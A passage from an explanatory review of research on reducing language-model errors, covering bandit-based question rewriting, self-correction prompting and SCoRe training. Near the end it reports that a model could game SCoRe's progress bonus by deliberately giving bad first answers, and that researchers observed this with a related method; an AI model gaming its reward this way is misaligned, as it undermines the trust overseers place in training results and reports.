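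Vagueness had the strongest link with error. Questions that the tagger marked as unspecific had 2.4 times the odds of falling into a worse category, with the other variables in the model held constant. That would raise a 30% chance to about 51%. Complex clauses multiplied the odds by 1.8, while questions with a verifiable answer had about a third of the odds of those without one. Rare words (1.10) and superlatives (0.90) hardly changed the odds, although both are known to trouble human readers.

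These are correlations across very different test sets, and some are hard to interpret. Questions marked as having complex clauses tended to produce more errors, but questions with more clauses tended to produce fewer, as did longer questions. This may be because long questions are more common in test sets that offer a passage or a choice of answers. Within the open-ended sets, longer questions tended to produce more errors.

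Knowing that a question's features are linked with risk also gives little guidance on how to rewrite it. A vague question may need more detail, but a rewriter can guess that detail wrongly, as in Kotte's "taking over payments" example. A system has to try several rewrites and compare the results to find out which one helps.

### How a contextual bandit learns

A bandit algorithm is a rule for balancing two aims: choosing the option that has worked best so far and testing others that might be better. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler who plays only the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one, but may waste money testing the others. A contextual bandit also receives some information before each choice, so it can learn which option is best in which situation. *Query Decomposition for RAG* (Petcu, Murray and colleagues, 2026) applies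 bandits to document search, to choose among parts of a complex query.

In Cho, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation*, the options are five rewriting instructions:

- paraphrase the question;
- simplify its grammar;
- disambiguate vague references, such as "it" or "last year";
- expand it with relevant details;
- clarify technical terms.

The information is the list of 17 features. The researchers tried several bandit algorithms, and the best of them was Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. For each rewrite it keeps a set of 17 weights, one per feature, that predict how good the answer will be. It does not treat these weights as known. It stores a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty for each, and handles a question like this:

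1. A language model tags the question with the 17 features.
2. For each of the five rewrites, the algorithm draws a random set of weights from the range it currently considers plausible.
3. It adds up the drawn weights of the features that are present, which gives a predicted score for each rewrite.
4. A language model rewrites the question with the highest-scoring instruction.
5. GPT-4o answers the rewritten question, and a program scores the answer between 0 and 1.
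6. The algorithm updates the weights of the rewrite it used and leaves the other four alone.

The random draw in step 2 makes the algorithm experiment. Suppose a question has only one feature, vagueness. After many trials on vague questions, the algorithm estimates that "expand" earns 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.05. It has barely tried "simplify", for which it estimates 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. "Expand" will usually get the higher draw, but "simplify" will get it about 31% of the time because its estimate is so uncertain.

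Suppose the algorithm then tries "simplify" and gets a score of 0.9. If individual scores also have a standard deviation of 0.20, it gives the old estimate and the new score equal weight, and the estimate for "simplify" rises to 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.14. The algorithm will now choose "simplify" for about three in four such questions. If the good score was a fluke, further trials will correct the estimate.

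Researchers judge a bandit by its regret, which is the score of the best option for a question minus the score of the option the bandit chose. If the best rewrite would have scored 0.9 and the bandit's choice scored 0.7, the regret is 0.2. If the bandit learns well, its regret should shrink as it handles more questions.

#### Scoring the answers

Cho and colleagues score each answer by comparing it with a reference answer in three ways:

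reward = 0.6 × judge + 0.3 × fuzzy match + 0.1 × BLEU-1

The judge, GPT-4o, scores a correct answer 1 and an incorrect one 0. Fuzzy match measures how similar the answer is to the reference, and BLEU-1 is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" earns 1. "The capital is Canberra" earns about 0.93, because only one of its four words is in the reference. So when two rewrites both lead to correct answers, one can get a higher reward because its answer is shorter.

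All three parts of the reward need a reference answer. QueryBandits can therefore learn on a test set, but a company running it for customers wouldn't have reference answers to their questions. It would have to train the system beforehand on questions with known answers and hope that the training also works for customers' questions, or replace the reward with a weaker signal, such as users' ratings.

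### The reported gains

In the August 2025 paper's main result, Thompson sampling with the 17 features had an 87.5% win rate against no rewriting. A win is a question that earns a strictly higher reward with the rewrite than without it. The fixed rewrites had win rates from 50.1% for "simplify" to 27.2% for "expand". The bandit's reported advantages of 42.6% over "paraphrase" and 60.3% over "expand" are percentage-point gaps between these win rates, not results of comparing the methods directly.

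In February 2026 the team released a revised version with accuracy figures. Averaged over 16 scenarios (the 13 test sets, with three of them used in two formats), accuracy was 0.766 with Thompson sampling, 0.681 without rewriting and 0.619 when every question was expanded. The poor result for expansion agrees with Kotte's finding that open-ended instructions to expand a query harm searches. The wording may be part of the problem, since in the revised version the instruction to expand includes inserting placeholders such as "[TIMEFRAME]" for missing details, which GPT-4o then has to answer around.

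The August paper illustrates the gain with a question about how many integers lie between 6 and 74/5. GPT-4o first answered 8, then gave the accepted answer, 9, after the bandit chose "expand". There are eight integers from 7 to 14, so 9 is right only if 6 is included. A rewrite can clarify whether a range includes its endpoints.

#### How the team chose the questions

The test questions were far from a random sample, because Cho and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-4o answered the original wording correctly and got one to three of five rewordings wrong. They then gave the bandit a reworded version to work on. So in nearly every case, GPT-4o had the necessary knowledge and the researchers knew that a better wording existed. The bandit's task was largely to undo a rewording that the researchers had introduced.

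This is a reasonable way to study sensitivity to wording, but it leaves out most questions. In the HalluciBot simulation, GPT-3.5 got one to three of the six versions wrong for 24% of the questions, and some of those would be excluded because the original must also be answered correctly. The questions left out include some that a model can't answer in any wording, where a rewrite doesn't help, and some that it answers correctly in every wording tested, where a rewrite can only make the answer worse. A trial on ordinary questions would measure how often that happens.

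The researchers also tested the unaltered benchmark questions, giving the bandit a sixth option of leaving the question as it was. It soon chose that option almost every time. They take this as evidence that GPT-4o had memorised the questions word for word, which is possible, as the benchmarks have been public for years. But professional question writers also tend to write clear questions that don't need rewriting. And if these trials used the same selection rule, GPT-4o had already answered every original question correctly, so no rewrite could have done much better.

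In the main trials, the bandit had no sixth option and had to rewrite every question.

### Checking the gains against the regret figures

The revised version also reports each method's average regret per question, which can be used to check the accuracy figures. Regret is the best available reward minus the reward received, so a method's average reward plus its average regret equals the average best available reward. That average depends on the questions and the available rewrites, so the sum should be the same for every method on a given test set.

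The table shows the calculation for the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. LinUCB is another contextual bandit, which favours options whose results are still uncertain.

| Method | Reported accuracy | Regret | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.807 | 0.099 | 0.906 |
| Always simplify | 0.834 | 0.073 | 0.907 |
| Always expand | 0.679 | 0.227 | 0.906 |
| Thompson sampling without the features | 0.887 | 0.084 | 0.971 |
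| Thompson sampling with the features | 0.852 | 0.151 | 1.003 |
| LinUCB with the features | 0.888 | 0.114 | 1.002 |

For the first three methods, the sums agree to within rounding, even though the methods' accuracies differ by more than 15 points. This suggests that the column labelled accuracy contains the average reward. The sums for the bandits are higher, and two of them exceed 1, the highest reward an answer can earn. The pattern is the same on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the sum is about 0.911 for no rewriting and for every fixed rewrite, but 1.005 for Thompson sampling with the features. In all 16 scenarios, that bandit's sum is 0.086 to 0.099 too high.

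The likely cause is a bonus for variety that the researchers add to the reward when comparing methods. The bonus is at most 0.1 per question and depends on how evenly the method has spread its choices over the five rewrites so far. A method that always chooses the same rewrite gets no bonus, and one that uses all five equally gets the full 0.1. With the features, the bandits typically used their most-used rewrite for 25–30% of questions and spread the rest over the others. A split of 28%, 22%, 20%, 17% and 13%, for example, gets a bonus of 0.098. Without the features, the bandits used one rewrite for 40–60% of questions, which gets a smaller bonus. This fits the table, where the excess is smaller for Thompson sampling without the features (0.065).

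If the accuracy figures include the bonus and the regret figures do not, subtracting a method's regret from the best available reward gives its real average reward. The 16 scenarios give these averages:

| Method | Reported accuracy | Average regret | Reward implied by the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.681 | 0.144 | 0.681 |
| Always expand | 0.619 | 0.207 | 0.618 |
| Thompson sampling with the features | 0.766 | 0.153 | 0.672 |

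By this calculation, the reported gain of 8.5 points becomes a loss of about one point. The regret averages here are calculated from the 16 separate results because some of the averages printed in the revised version do not match its rows. Using the printed average of 0.160 for the bandit would make its result slightly worse.

The team noticed that its bandits had more regret than some simpler methods, and attributed this to early experiments that lead to higher accuracy later. This could explain the mismatch if the accuracy figures came only from the later part of each run. But the mismatch should then vary with how much there was to learn in each test set, and it would be a coincidence for it to fall just under 0.1 in all 16. The bonus explains the narrow range, the upper limit and the smaller excess for the bandit that varied its choices less. The bonus explanation is inferred from published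 averages, and the scores for individual questions would confirm or refute it.

The August figures fit the same explanation. The paper's main measure openly includes the bonus, and Thompson sampling's total was 819, against 729 for no rewriting. With about 1,056 questions in each run, the difference is 0.085 per question, less than the maximum bonus. Total reward plus total regret is about 955 for each of the 15 methods, so the regret figures must also include the bonus and are not an independent check.

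#### How ties could become wins

The bonus may also explain the win rate. If GPT-4o answers "Canberra" to both the original question and the rewrite, both answers score 1, and a tie does not count as a win. Adding a bonus of 0.09 to the bandit's score makes it 1.09 against 1, which turns the tie into a win. The bandit would also win with a worse answer, as long as the difference was less than 0.09.

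The published formula for the win rate does not include the bonus, but the results are hard to explain without it. One of the bandits, EXP3, does not see the features, so it can learn at most which rewrite does best across a whole test set, not which one suits each question. Its win rate should therefore be similar to those of the fixed rewrites, perhaps a little above the 50.1% for "simplify". Cho and colleagues report 86.5%, only one point below their best bandit.

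### What is left for a bandit to learn

The regret figures suggest that Thompson sampling learned to avoid the worst rewrites. Its average reward was about 0.672, while choosing among the five rewrites at random would have given about 0.660. Always paraphrasing or always simplifying would have done slightly better (0.682), and so would leaving the questions unchanged. But each run was short, with an average of about 200 questions per rewrite from which to estimate 17 weights, and the average reward includes the early questions, when the system was still trying out rewrites. It might have come out ahead in a longer run.

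The size of the lead depends on whether the features help to choose between rewrites. Most of the strong ones seem to help predict whether the answer will be right, as HalluciBot tries to do, rather than which rewrite will work best. In the revised version, under all five rewrites, questions with a verifiable answer earned much higher rewards and ambiguous questions earned much lower ones. A feature that shifts the reward for every rewrite by a similar amount cannot help to choose between them. Some features did have different effects on different rewrites. Superlatives, for instance, went with worse results for "simplify", perhaps because it tends to remove the comparison.

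Always picking the best rewrite would have given an average reward of about 0.825, which is 14 points more than no rewriting. A perfect gate could have gained only 3 points on two of Kotte's three query sets. But some of the 14 points come from chance, and a bandit that looks only at the question cannot gain them. A model's answers vary, so the best of five attempts is usually better than a single attempt even if all five are equally good on average. When GPT-3.5 answered each question six times in the HalluciBot study, at least one answer was right for 78.3% of questions, against 68.0% for a single answer.

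A fairer test would use questions as users typed them, allow the bandit to leave a question unchanged, and report the share of correct answers with no bonus. As a control, GPT-4o would also need to answer the original question several times, to separate the effect of better wording from the effect of another try.

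## Can a model correct its own answer without outside information?

The simplest way to check a draft answer is to give it back to the model that wrote it. This method, called intrinsic self-correction, needs no search engine or second model, but any improvement has to come from knowledge or reasoning that the model could have used the first time. In experiments, it has raised scores by more than 25 points and lowered them by more than 60, and much of the difference comes from how researchers ran and scored the tests.

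### Two ways to revise a draft

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model to write, criticise and rewrite:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. With a new instruction, it writes feedback on the draft. The instruction includes examples of feedback that point to a specific fault and propose a change, such as replacing a slow loop with a formula.
3. It rewrites the draft, with all earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt.
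4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback contains a signal to stop, or for at most four rounds in the experiments.

Self-Refine, in which a model critiques and revises its own answer, raised scores by about 20 points on average across seven tasks and three OpenAI models. Several of the tasks, such as writing a more engaging reply or inventing an acronym, have no single right answer, so people or GPT-4 chose the version they preferred. GPT-4's reported gain on dialogue was 49.2 points, from 25.4% to 74.6%, but these two figures are the shares of votes for the original and the revised reply. Judges preferred the revised reply about three times in four, compared with half the time if they had chosen at random.

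Self-correction raised GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems from 92.9% to 93.1% and left GPT-3.5's at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its answers to these problems, although about a quarter of all its answers were wrong. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in accuracy rose to more than five percentage points.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced general feedback with specific questions. Their example is a request for politicians born in New York City:

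1. The model writes a draft list, which includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It receives the request and the draft, and writes check questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers the check questions in a new prompt that does not contain the draft. The answer for Clinton is Chicago.
4. It receives the draft and the check answers, and writes a final list without Clinton.

Step 3 leaves out the draft because a model that sees "born in New York" is more likely to give New York as the birthplace, as with Saratoga in Weston and Sukhbaatar's tests. Dhuliawala and colleagues measured the effect with Llama-65B on 56 requests of this kind. In the drafts, 17% of the listed names were right. This rose to 29% when the model wrote and answered the check questions while seeing the draft, and to 36% when it answered them without the draft.

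Most of that improvement came from shorter lists, which contained 77% fewer wrong names but also 36% fewer right ones. On 418 factual questions with several-part answers, the method added correct information, and the model supplied 46% of the correct parts, up from 38%.

A model can wrongly list Clinton among people born in a city and still give the right birthplace when asked where Clinton was born. This can happen because the first question goes from a city to people and the second from a person to a city, and Calderon and colleagues found that direction affects recall. The check fails if the model's stored fact is wrong. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this problem for fields such as engineering, where a model with no outside data may confirm its own errors.

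### Gains that needed an answer key

Other early experiments reported large gains on reasoning tests. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that in some of these experiments, a program compared the model's answer with the answer key after each round and stopped the process if the answer was right. The Google DeepMind-led team repeated the tests with and without the key, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options.

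| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rounds, with the key | Two rounds, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

With the answer key, the program never has the model revise a right answer, so the harm rate is zero by design. The key also reveals to the model which answers are wrong. On CommonSenseQA, guessing at random among the other four options, and then among the remaining three if the first guess was wrong, would find the right answer half the time. That would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

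Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. The evidence that revision doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it always does harm. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA. With the mildest of three review instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question.

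One round of self-correction takes three model calls. Huang and colleagues got better results by having an earlier version of GPT-3.5 answer each GSM8K problem three times and taking the most common answer, which raised accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field up to May 2024 and found other unfair comparisons. In some Self-Refine tasks, the first-draft instruction was weaker than the revision instruction and sometimes contained examples with wrong labels. Part of the apparent correction therefore came from a better instruction, as the DeepMind-led team also showed by improving the first prompt. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown, in a fair comparison, a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. They made an exception for tasks where checking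 is much easier than answering. Chain-of-Verification's list tasks qualify because the model can check each name separately.

### Instructions that imply a mistake

In one instruction, the DeepMind-led team told the model to "find problems with your answer". Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that this wording pushes a model to change its answer whether or not it was wrong. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field" when asked where to find a snake in tall grass. Told to find problems, it wrote that snakes also live in forests, and when told to improve its answer, it switched to "tropical forest". When told instead to verify whether its answer was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

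They compared the two kinds of instruction on six test sets. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | First answer | After "find problems" | After a neutral check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |

Liu and colleagues also set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. Raising the temperature made GPT-3.5's revisions worse but hardly affected GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the order of the reply. GPT-3.5 usually gave its verdict before its reasons, so a random error in the verdict carried through the rest of the reply, while GPT-4 gave its reasons first.

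The titles of the 2023 and 2024 papers contradict each other, but their measurements differ less than the titles do. Much of the loss in accuracy came from prompts that implied the answer was wrong. Without that wording, accuracy rose by an average of about one point or less. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 got one more question right out of 1,221 after a neutral prompt to check its answers.

### Right and wrong changes in 29 models

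Those studies tested a few models. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models in 82 pairings of a model with a test set, and published the results for each pairing. The test sets include BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. The medians below are calculated from those results.

| Test set | Pairings where accuracy fell | Median change | Largest fall | Largest rise |
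|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 20 of 28 | −0.6 points | −60.9 (Devstral 2) | +1.7 (Olmo-3.1-32B) |
| GSM8K | 10 of 28 | +0.1 points | −12.1 (Gemma 3 12B) | +25.5 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Corr2Cause | 9 of 26 | +0.1 points | −41.2 (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) | +27.6 (Qwen3-Coder-30B) |

Reviewing its own answer barely changed a typical model's accuracy. The extreme results may have little to do with reasoning. Devstral 2 scored 30.5% on BoolQ after revision, while guessing between yes and no would score about 50%. The scoring program probably could not read many of its revised answers.

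The largest rise on Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder's from 56.1% to 83.7%, is doubtful for another reason. The model may only have answered "no" more often. Three models scored exactly 84.77% before revising, which is probably the score for answering "no" every time. The revision instruction encouraged "no" answers by telling the model to correct any answer that the premise did not justify.

Self-correction can also produce a net gain while making many correct answers wrong. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 wrong answers but spoiled 44 of its 230 right ones, a harm rate of 19.1%.

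Zhang also varied the instruction for 11 models on BoolQ while keeping their first answers fixed. The five versions ranged from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral version lowered it the least. As the encouragement to switch grew stronger, the number of correct answers made wrong rose more than the number of wrong answers corrected. Liu and colleagues also found that wording affects the result, but they found a gain from a neutral check.

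#### Deciding when to revise, and when to stop

Zhang trained gates to determine whether to revise the first answer, using signs such as how much more confident the model was in "yes" than in "no" and whether the answer was in the expected format. The training required questions with known answers.

The best example is Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, which started at 80.8% accuracy. Revising every answer lowered this to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the gate selected raised it to 86.0%. The selected revisions corrected 276 wrong answers and made 106 correct answers wrong. For Qwen3-Coder on Corr2Cause, however, the gate left accuracy unchanged at 56.1%, so it produced none of the 27.6-point rise that occurred without it, whatever caused that rise.

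The gate beat both keeping every answer and revising every answer in 19 of 25 pairings on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Four of the five GSM8K wins were by a single question. Zhang could not confirm that every gate was trained and tested on separate questions, so some of the gains may be overstated.

A system that revises repeatedly also needs a stopping point. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, had six models revise their answers to questions about ambiguous pronouns and common misconceptions for up to five rounds. When the models wrote free-text answers, most of the improvements came in the first round or two, and later rounds made more right answers wrong. When the models chose from a list of options, they changed fewer answers, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

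### When only the format improves

A test can record a corrected error even though the model's reasoning was right all along, because the scoring program has to find the final answer in the model's text. Suppose a model solves a maths problem but reaches its length limit before it writes the answer line. The program marks the answer wrong. When the model is told to review its work, it writes a shorter reply that ends with the answer, and the program marks it right.

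Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how often this happens. They divided the change in accuracy into three parts:

change in accuracy = net repairs where both answers were readable + right answers that replaced unreadable ones − right answers that became unreadable

Only the first part shows the model replacing one answer with another. The main experiment tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The largest apparent gain was 14.5 points, for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Of those points, 13.8 came from answers that had been unreadable. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the whole gain of 10.5 points came from such answers.

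An unreadable answer might still contain a real mistake that the revision then corrected. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept each model's text from before and after revision and had the model add a final answer to it. They allowed only option letters or digits, so every answer was readable. The 14.5-point gain shrank to 5.3. Across the six pairings where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, this step removed between 55% and 85% (median 71%) of the difference between the total change and the part from readable answers. (The paper says there are eight such pairings, but only six in its table meet the 8% threshold.) The remaining 5.3 points could be real corrections, or the extra request for an answer may have helped.

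Format problems can also make revision look harmful. Chen and colleagues' first prompts often left too little room for the revised answer, and the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 5.3 points lower on MMLU after revision. With better prompts and more room, most of the missing answers were in the first drafts, and the same model scored 8.0 points higher after revision. On questions where both the first and revised answers were readable, its score fell by 2.3 points after revision, even with the better prompts.

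In five of six pairings, the two smallest Qwen models changed between 7% and 20% of their readable answers and lost 2 to 5 points as a result. The larger models kept almost all their readable answers on most tests. The exception among the question-answering tests was TriviaQA, where revision produced small but real gains of 3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.7 points for the 9-billion-parameter model.

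Chen and colleagues also tried a published instruction that tells a model to keep its answer if it is confident and update it otherwise. In earlier tests, the instruction, with a further round to settle disagreements, had raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 74.9% to 78.5%. On two Qwen3.5 models, accuracy fell slightly, from 81.8% to 81.5% on one and from 89.5% to 88.2% on the other. The program that extracts the final answers sometimes misread Qwen's, because the protocol marks them with double hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings.

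In a smaller test of two much larger models, including Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, all of the apparent gains of 8 to 27.5 points came from changes in answer format. But the program could not read 22% to 49% of the first answers, so this test provides little evidence of how well such models correct themselves when they have enough room to finish.

#### A second look at the largest gain on GSM8K

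The same problem may explain Llama-3.1-8B's 25.5-point gain in Zhang's study. Only 17.4% of its first answers were right, a very low score for school maths. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.7% in the same study, but 83.6% on the same test set in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In at least one of Zhang's GSM8K runs, the model had only 256 tokens (word pieces) for each answer, and the program extracted a whole number from the text. If the limit cut off the working, the program could have taken an intermediate result for the final answer. Chen and colleagues' method would miss this error, because the extracted answer is readable but isn't the one the model would have given with more tokens.

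Whether revision helps depends heavily on the model's initial accuracy. With a recovery rate of 35.0% and a harm rate of 19.1%, revision breaks even at an initial accuracy of about 65%. If Llama-3.1-8B had started at 83.6%, the same rates would have produced a loss of about 10 points. The rates would probably change too, but the published gain can't be used to predict how revision affects a model that has room to finish its answers.

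Format may also have affected Liu and colleagues' results. Their 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 initially scored 74.5% on GSM8K, well below the 3-billion-parameter version's 85.2%, and rose to 88.6% after revision. A larger model from the same family should not normally do so much worse on easy problems.

### Where checking is easier than answering

Some gains do look like real correction. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on tasks that differ in how easy an answer is to check. The easiest to check was satisfiability (SAT), in which the model has to assign true or false to each variable so that every part of a logical formula holds. For the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)", a draft that makes A true and both B and C false satisfies the first part but not the second. Finding a solution to a long formula can be very hard,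 but checking one only requires going through the parts in turn, and a failed part shows where the draft went wrong.

The other columns show BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (multiple-choice questions only), and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

| Model | SAT | BBEH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
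| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro; 2.5 Pro for the last column) | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

The changes to individual answers are more informative than the total scores. On SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers and changed none of its right ones to wrong ones. If it had merely been trying again, it would have lost some right answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same model corrected 12% of its wrong answers but changed 77% of its right ones to wrong ones, so it seems to have replaced one set of guesses with another. Its score rose slightly only because it had so few right answers to lose.

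Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate each type of task in BBEH for how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it needs. The average gain from revision correlated with ease of checking at 0.65 and with the amount of reasoning at 0.54, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Film recommendation, which scored low on both ratings, showed little or no gain.

In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. There is no simple test of whether a clue is good. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. It did better at Wordle, where every guess has to fit the earlier clues.

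The study compared revised answers only with first answers, not with several independent attempts, so it doesn't show that revision is the best use of the extra computation. Revision could also produce many repairs and little damage by making unreadable first answers readable. Counting the unreadable SAT answers would show how much of the gain came from checking.

Even so, ease of checking explains most of the pattern across these studies. Checking a SAT solution or one politician's birthplace is a different and easier task than producing the original answer, so it can expose an error in that answer. Reviewing a yes-or-no answer about a passage mostly means answering the same question again, so the model has little basis for telling a right draft from a wrong one. The outcome then depends heavily on whether the instruction pushes the model to change its answer.

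A model that reasons at length may already do the useful checking before it gives its first answer. That would explain why Gemini 3 Pro gained only about a point on BBEH, although it still had 16% of the questions wrong. On GSM8K, Zhang found that Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 correct ones to wrong. However, the length limit had cut short about half of its initial reasoning, and if the model had been able to finish, it might have had even fewer errors to correct.

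## Can training make a model better at correcting itself?

Prompting alone seldom makes a model's second answer much better than its first, so researchers have tried training models to correct themselves. Trained models change fewer of their right answers to wrong ones. On maths tests, though, most of the rise in final accuracy comes from better first answers, and models have learned to spot their errors more readily than to fix them.

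### Why examples of corrections are not enough

The obvious method is fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce chosen examples, in this case wrong answers followed by corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model answered competition maths problems, was told its solution might contain an error, and answered again. One training set kept only the cases where the second answer corrected the first. Another paired the model's wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model not to change correct answers.

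The table gives results on 500 test problems. The last two columns give shares of all 500 problems, and the last row is for SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues developed instead.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful repairs, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
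| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired answers, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A model trained only on successful corrections changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before, perhaps because every training example began with a wrong answer. Adding right answers to the paired set slightly improved the model's first answers, but revision then never changed whether an answer was right. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

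The examples also go out of date, because they contain the original model's mistakes and training changes which mistakes the model makes. During fine-tuning on paired answers, the model got better at repairing a fixed set of old answers and worse at repairing its own new ones. With code, fine-tuning likewise raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

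### SCoRe: rewarding the change between two answers

Reinforcement learning solves the problem of outdated mistakes, because the model practises on whatever it currently writes. It does not by itself prevent collapse. A model can earn full reward by improving between its two attempts, or by writing the best first answer it can and repeating it, and in the experiments plain reinforcement learning drifted towards repetition. SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, discourages this in two stages:

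1. Only the second answer earns a reward. A strong penalty applies if the first answer drifts from what the original model would have written, measured by how far the probabilities of its words have moved. The model can therefore earn more only by learning to change its answer.
2. Both answers earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the second also earns a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and α is a positive constant, the reward for the second answer is r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁).

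Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) later re-ran SCoRe with α = 10 in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. At that setting, a second answer scores 11 if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if both answers are right, 0 if both are wrong, and −10 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A model could exploit such a bonus by deliberately giving bad first answers and then correcting them. Abbasloo and Cheng saw this happen while developing a related method, but not with SCoRe on the maths problems, where first answers improved.

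In the main result from 2024, training improved self-correction on maths by 15.6 points. The untrained model's second answers scored 11.2 points lower than its first, while the trained model's scored 4.4 points higher. Of this improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The share of right first answers that became wrong (the harm rate) fell from 30.0% to 2.3%, while the share of wrong first answers that were corrected (the recovery rate) rose from 9.7% to 14.5%. The untrained model's loss was unusually large, probably because the instruction hinted at an error. With Self-Refine's prompts, it lost only one point.

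For deciding whether to train a model for two attempts, it is more useful to compare SCoRe with training for a single answer. When Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a single answer, accuracy reached 61.8%. SCoRe reached 64.4% on its second answer, solving 13 more problems out of 500, but it has to generate two answers per problem.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, SCoRe training did help the model fix more of its wrong answers. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points from the first answer to the second, compared with 3.0 for Gemini 1.0 Pro without this training, and most of the extra gain came from these fixes. First answers became slightly worse, with two fewer problems solved.

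Much stronger models have since replaced both Gemini models, and later re-runs on open models have been less favourable to the two-stage design. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared SCoRe with plain reinforcement learning over two attempts. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, final accuracy on the same 500 maths problems was 63.9% with SCoRe and 64.0% with plain reinforcement learning. On the 7-billion-parameter version, SCoRe was ahead by half a point on average across four maths sets. The original SCoRe code was not public, so the team wrote their own version, and differences between the two could explain some of the less favourable result.

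### Teaching a model to judge its answers

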